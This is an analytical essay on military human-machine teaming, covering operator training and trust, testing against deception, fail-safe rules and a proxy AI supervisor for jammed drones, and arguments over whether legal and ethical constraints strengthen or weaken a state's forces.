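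CSET is especially wary of the all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that would identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands to drones. Because users can ask it for anything, they will probably give it jobs that nobody has tested it on. By contrast, US Navy crews let the Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun for last-ditch defence, fire automatically only under strict conditions and by a known procedure.

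Operators should then learn what the software does well and badly, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam for their particular role. CSET also wants units to recertify at regular intervals. An operator certified last year may no longer be competent if the software has been updated three times since or the enemy has started using decoys.

Training should aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine about as much as its reliability in the present conditions warrants. Telling people to be careful probably won't achieve this, given that automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI. Instructors could mix wrong recommendations into realistic exercises, tell operators afterwards which ones they missed, and record how often they accept bad advice and reject good advice. Both measures are needed because an operator who rejects every recommendation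 would never approve a wrong strike but would also reject all the good advice.

Soldiers also need to know why a machine behaves as it does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The platoon could easily think the vehicle had grown attached to him, when its software is giving too much weight to familiar data. This mistake is harmless unless someone relies on the vehicle to be loyal under fire.

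Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model how people and software might adapt to each other. They track six quantities, including trust, the operator's mental workload and how much authority the software has. Authority changes at this rate in their example:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

One simulation covered a one-hour assessment of proportionality for a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences. The attack might also cut hospital data links. For the first 30 minutes, the person and the software learned from each other, and the software's authority rose slowly. Then trust collapsed and the software abruptly lost its authority. The expected military advantage turned negative, while the expected civilian harm stayed high.

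No people took part, so the result follows from equations and values that the researchers chose. At the starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, the awareness and uncertainty terms cancel out, and the software gains authority only because the operator trusts it. In a real team with that rule, misplaced trust would give a bad program more authority. The software's sudden loss of authority is also worth rehearsing, since the staff would have to take back a half-finished assessment at its most difficult point.

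### Testing under jamming and deception

Feldman and colleagues take their title from the war elephants of ancient armies, which were powerful and trainable but dangerous when surprised. In 266 BC the defenders of Megara covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the elephants of Antigonus Gonatas, a Macedonian king. The elephants fled and the siege failed. Afterwards Antigonus had his elephants live alongside pigs.

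A test should expose the human-machine team to enemy deception and disruption before the battle. In a test of the six drones, a team playing the enemy could put out decoy launchers and crane lorries, jam two of the drones, blur some images and plant a false entry about the depot. The testers should measure the performance of the whole team, including how many wrong strikes the operator approves and how long she takes to notice the fault.

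Feldman and colleagues also warn that if every weapon runs the same model, an enemy could defeat them all with one trick. They propose installing several models with different designs or training data and letting AI operators switch between them. This should help, but the same decoy may fool models trained on similar pictures, so testers would have to check that the models fail in different ways.

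A project can succeed after a poor first trial. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the trial did not go especially well. Operators and engineers kept revising the software together, and by 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting.

### When the link fails

The basic options for a drone that loses its link are still those Scharre described, from fail-safe to fail-deadly. Ukraine has used drones that keep working without supervision when Russia jams them. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) calls this use of AI "last mile targeting", a term that covers weapons that lose contact with their operators and those with only limited autonomy.

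Feldman and colleagues propose using a second AI to supervise the AI that controls a weapon. During training and normal operations, this "proxy operator" observes the human operators and learns how they supervise the weapon. If jamming cuts them off, the proxy takes over. A failsafe made of ordinary software with fixed rules backs up the proxy. It activates if the AI behaves oddly or goes too long without human supervision, and it can withdraw the weapon from the fight.

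They describe the proxy as keeping the spirit of a human in the loop, but once the link is down, nobody is in the loop in the usual sense. The proxy has learned from what people did in earlier situations, and an enemy who jams the link may well be about to try something new. It may also share the weapon's blind spots, since both are pattern-matching systems.

The fixed rules are the more convincing part, because a commander can read and test them in advance. The drones might stop attacking after five minutes without a link, keep tracking for another fifteen, and then fly home. An enemy who discovers this rule can send them home with twenty minutes of jamming, which may be acceptable near a village but not over a column of advancing tanks. Rules also depend on their data, so a ban on firing within 200 metres of a civilian building protects only the buildings that the map marks as civilian.

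The three proposals differ mainly in where they put human judgement:

| | Meaningful human command | SYNTHComm | War Elephants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's main job | State the purpose and limits of each mission | Build constraints and weights into the software, and staff checkpoints at thresholds | Monitor the models and switch between them |
| Machine's freedom | Chooses the method and reports when it reaches a limit | Acts within the weighted constraints | Fights while human or proxy operators supervise it |
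| If the link fails | May exceed a reporting limit and get approval afterwards | Constraints still apply, with no separate procedure given | The proxy takes over, and fixed rules can withdraw the weapon |
| Evidence | A fictional story | Two short articles | Historical analogies and a design |

All three schemes are only proposals, and none of the publications reports a trial. Some of their parts are in use, such as the restricted automatic mode on the Navy's gun and the Ukrainian drones that cope with jamming, but that doesn't show that the complete schemes would work. The schemes are partly compatible, because a commander could state intent as Hepworth and colleagues suggest and still want a fixed rule for recalling the drones.

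### Records for review

The log should let an investigator reconstruct what the operator knew. For each recommendation, it should record the software version, the limits in force, the evidence on the screen, the time the operator spent, her decision and the state of the link. It should also record whether AI contributed, which the Pentagon could not establish for its 2024 strikes in Iraq. The drones should send this data while they can, because some won't return.

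CSET recommends a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who already handle safety. This person would teach colleagues about the software, document its flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. Reports should go above the unit's commander, who may have contributed to an incident by setting an unrealistic pace. The officer should record refusals and near misses as well as accidents. If operators keep refusing targets near one depot, the depot's database entry may be wrong, and reviewing the record could expose the error before anyone fires.

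### Skills and staff numbers

Planning staff who leave routine work to software risk losing skill, as does the analyst who no longer identifies vehicles herself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Those studies found a correlation, so weaker thinkers may use the tools more. Either way, a headquarters can help maintain its staff's skills with little effort by regularly planning a day's operations with the software switched off, then comparing the result with the software's plan.

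The best-known claim about staff numbers is that, for the XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq War. The comparison spans two decades and different circumstances, so it can't isolate the effect of the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for similar savings in their two cases but warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time complex judgements still need.

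If the figure is literally true, 20 people without the software could do about 1 per cent of the work, and the other 1,980 would no longer be there to help. Even with the software running, carefully checking 1,000 recommendations a day would take 21 reviewers, more than the whole team. A force that cuts its staff to 20 therefore also limits how carefully it can check its targets, unless it hires separate reviewers or attacks fewer targets.

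## The claim that skilled people and legal commitment give an advantage

A headquarters that gives 20 people the work of 2,000 depends heavily on the skill of those 20. Robert Work, who promoted centaur teams inside the Pentagon as deputy defence secretary, expected this to favour the United States. Other writers think law helps too, because it can make armed forces decide more carefully. Together these ideas form the claim that skilled people and legal commitment give a state a military advantage. Legal commitment means a force's settled practice of following the law of armed conflict and holding its members to account.

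### Where the claim comes from

Work made his case in speeches about the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to stay ahead of China and Russia. An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strength with a different strength. In the 1950s American planners relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet army's numbers, and in the 1970s they turned to precision-guided weapons. By 2015 Russia and China were building guided weapons too, and Work expected AI to reach everyone because commercial companies were developing it. He therefore looked for an advantage in the people who would use it.

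In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) hypothesized that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he cited the Soviet Union's plan to fully automate its system for finding and striking targets. He predicted that people who grew up with modern technology in a democracy would beat those who grew up with it under authoritarian rule.

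Work wasn't consistent about how long this advantage would last. According to *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, a news report of another speech, he said authoritarian forces would "never, ever" match the creativity and initiative of American troops. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* quotes him calling people the "number one advantage", though the reporter, not Work, says China can't copy them. But when a questioner at the first speech asked for an advantage that China or Russia couldn't duplicate, Work declined to promise an enduring one. If rivals became better at empowering junior leaders and letting them fail, he said, "that's going to be a problem".

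Earlier in the speech he had said that such a change might help the United States in the long run by making the rival's forces more democratic. On this reasoning, almost anything China does would favour America, because rivals who distrust their soldiers lose and those who trust them become friendlier. His answer to the questioner is easier to test.

Work said little about law as a source of strength. *The Centaur's Dilemma* (Baker, 2020) examines how national security law should apply to AI, including whether governments should make some decisions at machine speed at all. James Baker is a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces and a former legal adviser to the National Security Council. Avril Haines, once deputy national security adviser, praised the book for treating law as a tool for "wiser and more strategic decisions". For example, if a named officer must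 approve each strike, staff in a busy headquarters also know whom to ask. This is a reason to think that law can improve decisions, but the book is more a guide to governing AI than a theory of how to beat a rival.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) also see a Western advantage in people. Their policy guide for Britain and the United States, *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, came from the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, and drew on three workshops in London and Washington. They argue that the West can't count on having better technology than China, so it should use strengths that are hard to copy. Their list includes trust in soldiers to innovate at the lowest level, experience of combining different kinds of forces, and freedom from endemic corruption, heavy censorship and promotion for loyalty.

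Law isn't on the list. A short passage on ethics calls meaningful human control critical, but doesn't present it as an advantage over anyone.

None of these works makes the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises:

1. People whom commanders trust with initiative use machines better.
2. Legal duties force an army to test its machines, keep records and make clear who has authority.
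3. Lawful conduct keeps allies, suppliers and the public willing to help.
4. Rivals whose leaders distrust their own officers can't imitate this.

### Initiative and the use of machines

Kaushal and colleagues cite Ukraine, where both sides have made small changes to the GPS coordinates in each other's systems. They say that winning engagements has depended on noticing such errors early and compensating for them. In the launcher case, a shift of a hundred metres might make the rocket hit the depot. An analyst has a chance of catching this error only if allowed to question the coordinates rather than ordered to pass them on.

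Work liked to cite the years between the world wars, when all the great powers could buy tanks, aircraft and radios. As Breaking Defense recounts, France had more and better-armoured tanks than Germany in 1940, but it hadn't given them radios or independent-minded commanders. This is good evidence that people and organisation can matter more than equipment, but poor evidence that democracy gives an advantage, since it was Nazi Germany that had the independent-minded commanders.

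In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won more than three-quarters of their wars since the early nineteenth century. They gave two main explanations. Elected leaders avoid wars they expect to lose, and soldiers from democracies show more initiative and better leadership in battle. Only the second explanation supports Work's claim, because choosing wars carefully would produce victories even with average troops.

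Critics have weakened both parts of this finding. When Alexander Downes (2009) counted draws as well as wins and losses, and separated states that started wars from those that joined later, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long (2004) reanalyzed the data on battles and found that much of democracy's apparent effect came from things that often accompany it, including education and good relations between soldiers and politicians.

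Biddle and Long's result is compatible with a version of Work's claim. An army with well-educated soldiers whom its government trusts may well fight better, and the United States might have such an army. However, a dictatorship could educate its soldiers too. Nearly all the battles in this research took place before anyone used AI, so the research can't show whether initiative helps people work with software.

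Skilled people with initiative may not always give an advantage. Pooled experiments on human-AI teams found that when software is better than people at a task, adding a person tends to lower performance. An officer with a lot of initiative and no extra information may overrule good advice more often. Initiative should help most when people on the spot have information the machine lacks, such as that a shift has just started at the depot.

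Decentralised units could also become hard to coordinate. Kaushal and colleagues compare them with computerised trading, which gave individual traders more control but made markets more complex and less predictable. If ten companies each replan their attack within a minute, they may confuse the brigade that has to supply them as well as the enemy.

An army could test the premise by giving two similar groups of officers the same software, feeding both groups false data, and letting only one group depart from the software's plans. No one seems to have published such a trial.

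### Testing, records and clear authority

Some legal duties do require testing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, which requires finding out how the weapon behaves. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The protocol doesn't state how many trials are enough or require a log of each recommendation that software makes. An army can therefore have lawyers and weapons reviews and still be unable to reconstruct a strike, as happened when the Pentagon couldn't say whether it had used AI in Iraq in 2024.

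The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which began in 2022, is a better test of the premise. It placed staff in the regional commands to study civilian life in areas where American forces might strike. Some of them acted as a red team, which challenges a plan by looking for mistakes and alternatives. In the launcher case, such a team might ask why the headquarters is so sure that the vehicle doesn't belong to the depot.

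Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave commanders three options in early 2025: cut 65 per cent of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most. Two rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wrote that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". It also warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

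Commanders tend to defend their own staff, and the article cites no measurements of accuracy before and after the programme began. Still, officers running air campaigns had good reason to get rid of anything that slowed them down, and they asked to keep the programme, so their testimony is more persuasive than a similar statement from an advocacy group.

But the programme goes further than the law of armed conflict requires, so its success would be evidence that knowing a lot about civilians gives an advantage, rather than that legal commitment itself does. A general who cared only about accuracy might hire the same people. A legal duty adds some protection for their jobs when a general or minister doesn't see the point of them, but that protection has turned out to be weak.

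The Pentagon is also trying to make legal checks faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on weapons that stop drones. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. This is reasonable, since drones can kill soldiers while a review is pending, and a ten-day review may be thorough. But the order requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals, so a reviewer with a mild doubt will find it easier to approve.

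### Local people, allies and suppliers

Studies of Afghanistan and Iraq suggest that killing civilians can make an insurgency worse. In Afghanistan, Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and colleagues (2010) estimated that a typical incident in which NATO-led forces killed two civilians led to about six more violent incidents in the same district over the next six weeks. In Iraq, Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, perhaps because local people stopped giving information to whichever side was responsible.

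Evidence from Vietnam comes closer to an experiment. American officials used a computer to turn the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score and round it to a grade. The grades influenced where aircraft bombed. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018) compared hamlets just above and just below the rounding thresholds, which were otherwise much alike. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity.

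Some evidence conflicts with this. Jason Lyall (2009) studied Chechnya, where Russian artillery shelled some villages more or less at random. He compared 159 shelled villages with similar ones that hadn't been shelled, and found that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. Brutality can evidently suppress resistance in some places for a while, especially when a small population has nowhere to go. So the results from Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam are a strong reason to expect that harming civilians will hurt the side that does it, though it doesn't always.

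If the strike on the launcher kills two people in the depot and the Afghan estimate applies, the colonel should expect about six more attacks on his side's troops. He has to weigh those attacks against the harm the strike would prevent, and he might accept them if the launcher was about to fire on a town.

All these studies measure harm rather than legality. A strike that kills civilians can be lawful if the expected deaths weren't excessive, but that is unlikely to console the victims' relatives. An army that wants local people on its side may therefore have to be more careful than the law requires. This benefit also depends on the kind of war, since two fleets fighting in the open ocean have no local population to win over.

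With allies and suppliers, legality matters more directly, because their courts and officials apply legal tests:

- In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 jets to Israel, citing a clear risk of serious violations of the law of war in Gaza.
- In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences for Israel on similar grounds, but exempted parts that went into the shared F-35 supply chain.
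- In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the military was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The company based this on its terms of service, not on the law of war.
- In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because British officials considered American strikes on the boats illegal. Britain didn't confirm this.

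The Microsoft case is especially relevant to human-machine teams because a force can lose rented software much faster than tanks it owns. But Israel kept most of its foreign support and went on fighting, and the British exemption protected the most important item. States that care little about the law can also find suppliers, as Russia did when it bought drones from Iran and shells from North Korea. Lawful conduct probably matters most to a state whose partners are democracies with independent courts, which describes the United States and its main allies.

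Allies may also carry on without a partner. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, report that a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September without a delegation from the United States, which had helped to found the effort. The absence is a sign of disagreement, but not yet of any ally withholding help.

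The public at home is less reliable. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), about 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. But Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016) found that Americans' support for drone strikes fell when they heard that the strikes violated international law. These results can both be true if people care about the law but care more about their own soldiers. A government can't assume that voters will punish unlawful conduct in a war they think they might lose.

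### What China's army does with machines

If Work's hypothesis is right, we should expect China's army to distrust its officers and replace them with machines. There is plenty of evidence of distrust. For years, Chinese military newspapers have used the slogan "five incapables" to describe officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Dennis Blasko, a retired American military attaché, has collected many such complaints, though they may be exaggerated because they are partly meant to encourage better training. Political commissars also share authority with commanders, and the Communist Party has removed many senior officers since 2023.

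There is much less evidence that distrust leads to full automation. According to Kaushal and colleagues, China's army has mostly emphasised AI to help senior headquarters handle large amounts of information and to let theatre commanders direct tactical formations themselves. In this system, machines take over much of the junior officer's discretion, but a general still gives the orders.

The party may also have reasons to distrust machines. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander to play the most senior role in computer war games, but had confined it to the laboratory in line with the principle that the party commands the army. A leadership that fears disobedient generals is unlikely to trust a program whose decisions it can't explain. In his prediction, Work considered only the party's distrust of people.

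Central control may also not be worse. Kaushal and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" which approach holds more promise. China's approach depends on communications that survive attack. If they survive, a theatre commander could bring many units together against one weak point while Western companies were still consulting their neighbours. If jamming cuts the links, units that have never had to decide for themselves will struggle. The better choice therefore depends partly on how well each side can jam the other, which neither knows for certain before a war.

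The word "can't" in the premise is too strong. Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), shows that authoritarian armies differ widely. North Vietnam trained its soldiers realistically, promoted officers largely on merit and let them make decisions. South Vietnam's leaders feared coups and mostly did the opposite, which weakened their army. In her account, dictators choose practices that weaken their armies when they fear their own officers more than a foreign enemy. China's leaders could therefore loosen control if they came to fear defeat more than disloyalty, though the recent purges suggest that they haven't.

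Russia is a more recent reason for caution. Its army is not known for trusting junior officers, but in 2024 it was the first to use large numbers of drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. Ukraine then had to catch up. Central direction can help an army produce one good idea in quantity, even if it is bad at generating ideas.

American culture also does not guarantee that good ideas spread. Scharre told Breaking Defense in 2015 that America's institutions were its main disadvantage, even if its people were its main advantage. He complained that the Pentagon's bureaucracy moved at a "glacial pace" and turned good ideas into bloated projects.

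### Skill without law, and law without skill

The German army of the Second World War was highly skilled and took part in atrocities on an enormous scale. Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and historian, estimated that its ground troops inflicted casualties on British and American forces at a rate about 50 per cent higher than they suffered. Other historians dispute his figures, but few doubt that German units fought well or that mission command was one reason. Germany still lost to enemies, including Stalin's Soviet Union, that had far more people and factories. Neither the army's skill nor its crimes alone can explain why it lost.

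An army can also follow the law but lack skill. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were badly prepared for false alarms, but nobody found that they had meant to break the law. A lawyer beside them could have done little to help, because the information on their screens was wrong.

Skill and legality overlap in the important task of finding out what is at the aim point. The officer who discovers that the vehicle is a crane lorry has prevented an unlawful killing and saved a rocket. This is why Central Command could describe a civilian-protection programme as a way to become more lethal. The overlap ends once everyone agrees that the target is a launcher and that there are thirty people in the depot. A more skilled officer might find a way to hit the launcher without hitting the people, but if there is no such way, the law may require the colonel to let the launcher go.

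Evidence that skilled people give an advantage doesn't show that legal commitment does too, and a government that wants both has to accept the burdens of both. It also can't claim the benefits of legal commitment if it has stopped keeping that commitment.

### Whether the United States keeps the commitment

In a report of 13 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) assessed the plan behind the civilian-harm programme. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions and was due for completion by the end of September 2025. Officials had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but they had fully completed none by the deadline.

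Some of the trouble began before Hegseth arrived. The Pentagon was slow to hire qualified people. Its steering committee didn't settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. Only three of ten major commands could show that they had even partly addressed civilian surroundings in their operational or contingency plans. The inspector general also doubted whether the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the words officers use for degrees of certainty. Those words matter to the colonel in the launcher case, who has to decide what to do about an analyst's "probably".

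In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025. The centre needed the database for three of the nine purposes that Congress set for it.

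According to Defense One, the number of staff fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 people, but it had one when the war with Iran began. It is impossible to know whether a full team would have noticed the playground at Minab, though looking for such things was part of its job.

The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. In the law and policy journal Just Security, the advocacy group CIVIC goes further and says that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. CIVIC also questions the inspector general's independence, since President Trump dismissed the previous one. If those doubts are justified, the report's criticism is more credible, because a loyal appointee would have had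 reason to soften it.

The Pentagon disputes part of this. Its policy chief said that reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. The Joint Staff wanted the report to say that the department was still meeting its legal requirements, but the inspector general found that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands had warned that the cuts risked failed strikes, damaged alliances, lost legitimacy and stronger local resistance. Their warnings cover nearly all the benefits claimed for lawful conduct, but they rest on professional judgement, not on a study.

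These findings don't prove that American forces have abandoned the law of armed conflict, since a force can obey it without a special programme, as the United States claimed to do before 2022. But other parts of the system meant to ensure obedience have also shrunk. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth's Pentagon fired the military's top lawyers, who advise leaders on the law of war. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out, told The Intercept that officials had kept a remnant of the programme mostly so they could say they were following the law. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but his description fits the staffing figures.

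This weakens the premise that legal duties force an army to be careful. Congress had required both the policy and the centre by law, and the department still let them decline, partly by not announcing a decision that anyone could challenge. A legal duty forces an army to be careful only if a court, a legislature or a senior officer can enforce it.

The cuts may not be permanent. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reports that the commanders who had answered Hegseth's poll supported Colby. Before the cuts, all the civilian-protection work cost about $80 million a year, and officials expect the new version to cost less.

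## The claim that ethical constraints weaken a state

Some argue that strict ethical rules make a state easier to beat. A rule that makes a commander wait for approval delays action, and a rule against a type of weapon gives up whatever that weapon could have done. A rival who ignores both rules can act sooner and use the weapon. A small difference might decide a war between well-matched forces, and a rival who expects to win is more likely to start one. Restraint could then harm the people it was meant to protect, because a defeated state can't protect anyone's civilians, including its own.

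The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up with Robert Work as vice-chairman, came close to this position in its 2021 final report. It called defending without AI against an enemy that acts at machine speed "an invitation to disaster". It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". But the commission accepted several other constraints. It assumed that a human would authorise the use of such weapons and that engineers would test them properly, and it wanted the United States to declare that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons.

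Pete Hegseth's Pentagon goes further in the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) holds that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no estimate of either risk. (Alignment is how closely a system does what people intend.) The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In September 2025, Hegseth had told a gathering of generals that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

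### Four kinds of constraint

People who say that ethics slows an army down may have any of four things in mind, and each costs something different.

| Constraint | Example | Who can lift it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Ban on attacks with excessive civilian harm | No government alone, if it is international law, or the legislature, if it is a statute | Some targets, and time to check the rest |
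| National policy | Senior review of some autonomous weapons | The defence secretary | Delay before units get the weapon |
| Ethical principle | NATO's principle that AI should be traceable | Whoever adopted it | Very little, until someone turns it into a test or a record |
| Supplier's terms | Ban on using a language model for lethal autonomous warfare | The company | One product for one use, and doubt about whether it will refuse other tasks |

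The January strategy leaves legal constraints in place. The Barrier Removal Board can waive policies and principles, and a separate instruction removes suppliers' terms by requiring contracts to allow "any lawful use". The strategy therefore doesn't claim that the law of armed conflict weakens the United States, though Hegseth's remark about rules of engagement comes closer to that claim.

In the launcher case, the law might require the colonel to give up the target. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would not restrict him, since he approves the strike himself. It would restrict him only if he wanted the model to fire on its own.

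### What the delays come from

Some ethical constraints clearly slow a military down, especially in air defence, but most of the delays criticised in the January strategy have other causes. Its list of "blockers" covers data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. Defense One interprets the strategy as including responsible AI among the blockers. Of the items on the list, only testing and certification do much to protect people from a bad weapon. The rest are mostly office procedures, which even a commander with no ethical concerns would want to speed up.

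Some of the delay may come from officers believing in rules that don't exist. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that, contrary to many news reports, American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. An officer who believes it does may never propose one, and she can't get a waiver because there is no rule to waive. Vague rules have a similar effect. If an officer can't tell what "appropriate" human judgement means, the safest choice for her career is to stay well within the strictest reading.

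Nobody seems to have measured how much time forces lose to rules they wrongly believe exist and how much they lose to real ones. Still, explaining a rule properly adds no risk to anyone, so it makes sense to try that before abolishing the rule. The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023 partly to explain its rules better.

### Whether rivals are unconstrained

The premise about rivals is largely right about formal promises on autonomous weapons, as China's and Russia's papers for the UN talks show. It is less convincing about what rivals will let machines do in practice, since China's Communist Party is wary of AI commanders. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can verify that the other is complying, but both have a reason to comply, because a machine that might start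 a nuclear war without the leader's approval benefits neither of them.

Even a completely unconstrained rival doesn't necessarily win. The Department of War claims large American advantages in computing, AI models, capital markets and data from two decades of operations, which it says "no other military can replicate". If so, a rival's freedom from rules would have to outweigh all these advantages to decide a war. Hegseth's officials could rightly reply that a lead shrinks if the country holding it moves slowly, but that is a reason to remove the rules that cause the most delay and provide the least protection, not to remove rules in general.

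### Weapons that fail their owners

Before the Second World War, the US Navy barely tested its new Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, partly to save money. In combat the torpedo ran too deep, and often exploded early or not at all. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* hit a stationary Japanese tanker with one dud after another. The Navy took until late that year to fix the faults. In October 1944 a different model of torpedo, fired by the submarine *Tang*, circled back and sank her, killing 78 of her crew.

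Testing is one of the blockers on the January list, though nobody at the time would have called it an ethical constraint or skipped those tests for ethical reasons. It protects the force's own soldiers as well as civilians. Iraq was firing so few missiles the week that Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 that the batteries did their own side more harm than any rule about human approval could have done.

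Unreliable weapons also affect deterrence, which depends on what a rival believes. A rival might be tempted to attack a state that has publicly given up a useful weapon, or one whose untested drones it has seen crash into each other. Something similar happened in 2025, when a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another ran into it.

### When dropping a constraint pays

A simple model puts these considerations together. Dropping a constraint pays only if:

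gain > added chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose that letting a weapon fire without approval brings a benefit of 5 units, because it catches more launchers before they move. It also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, such as shooting down an ally's airliner, that would do 80 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.10 × 80 = 8 units, so the state is 3 units worse off on average. The units are arbitrary but must be the same for benefit and harm.

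| Gain | Added chance of failure | Cost of failure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 80 | −3 |
| 5 | 5% | 80 | +1 |
| 5 | 10% | 30 | +2 |
| 8 | 10% | 80 | 0 |

With a gain of 5 and a possible loss of 80, the state breaks even when the added chance of that loss is 6.25 per cent. The decision therefore depends on whether the real figure is nearer 5 or 10 per cent, which an army learns by testing. An army that drops the test to save time has to guess the figure it needs to judge whether dropping the test was wise. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 15 per cent, the result could be anywhere from +3.4 to −7.

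The enormous stakes of a major war don't by themselves favour speed, because a weapon that helps prevent defeat can also start a war by accident. Suppose losing a major war counts as a loss of 1,000. A defender of the constraint argument can then reply that cutting the chance of defeat by one percentage point is worth 10, more than the expected loss of 8. This is the right way to argue for speed, and it explains why people who fear defeat accept occasional accidents. But if the weapon also adds one percentage point to the chance of an unwanted war with the same loss of 1,000, that adds an expected loss of 10 and cancels the benefit. No one can estimate either change in probability with much confidence.

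The model can also give misleading results if the force counts only its own losses. The colonel's side gains from destroying the launcher, while the people in the depot suffer much of the harm from a mistake. If the force ignores their deaths, far more constraints will look worth dropping.

### Two states in a race

The model so far has one state in it. Now suppose that two equal states, A and B, each decide whether to keep a constraint. A state that drops it alone gains 5 at the other's expense. If both drop it, their gains cancel out. Either way, a state that drops the constraint takes on an expected failure cost of 3, as in the table's third row, where a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 comes to 3. A's result comes first in each pair:

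| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
| A drops | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

A does better by dropping the constraint whether B keeps it (+2 instead of 0) or drops it (−3 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both drop the constraint and end up at −3, although they could have stayed at 0 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has been foolish, and telling either one to show more restraint on its own would be bad advice.

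The result depends heavily on the failure cost, though. With the cost of 8 from the first example, if B drops the constraint, A loses 5 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it too, so A should keep it whatever B does. "Our rivals will do it" is a reason to follow only if the weapon is reliable enough to be worth having. The two states are in a trap when the expected failure cost is between 0 and 5. Above 5, each can keep the constraint without any agreement.

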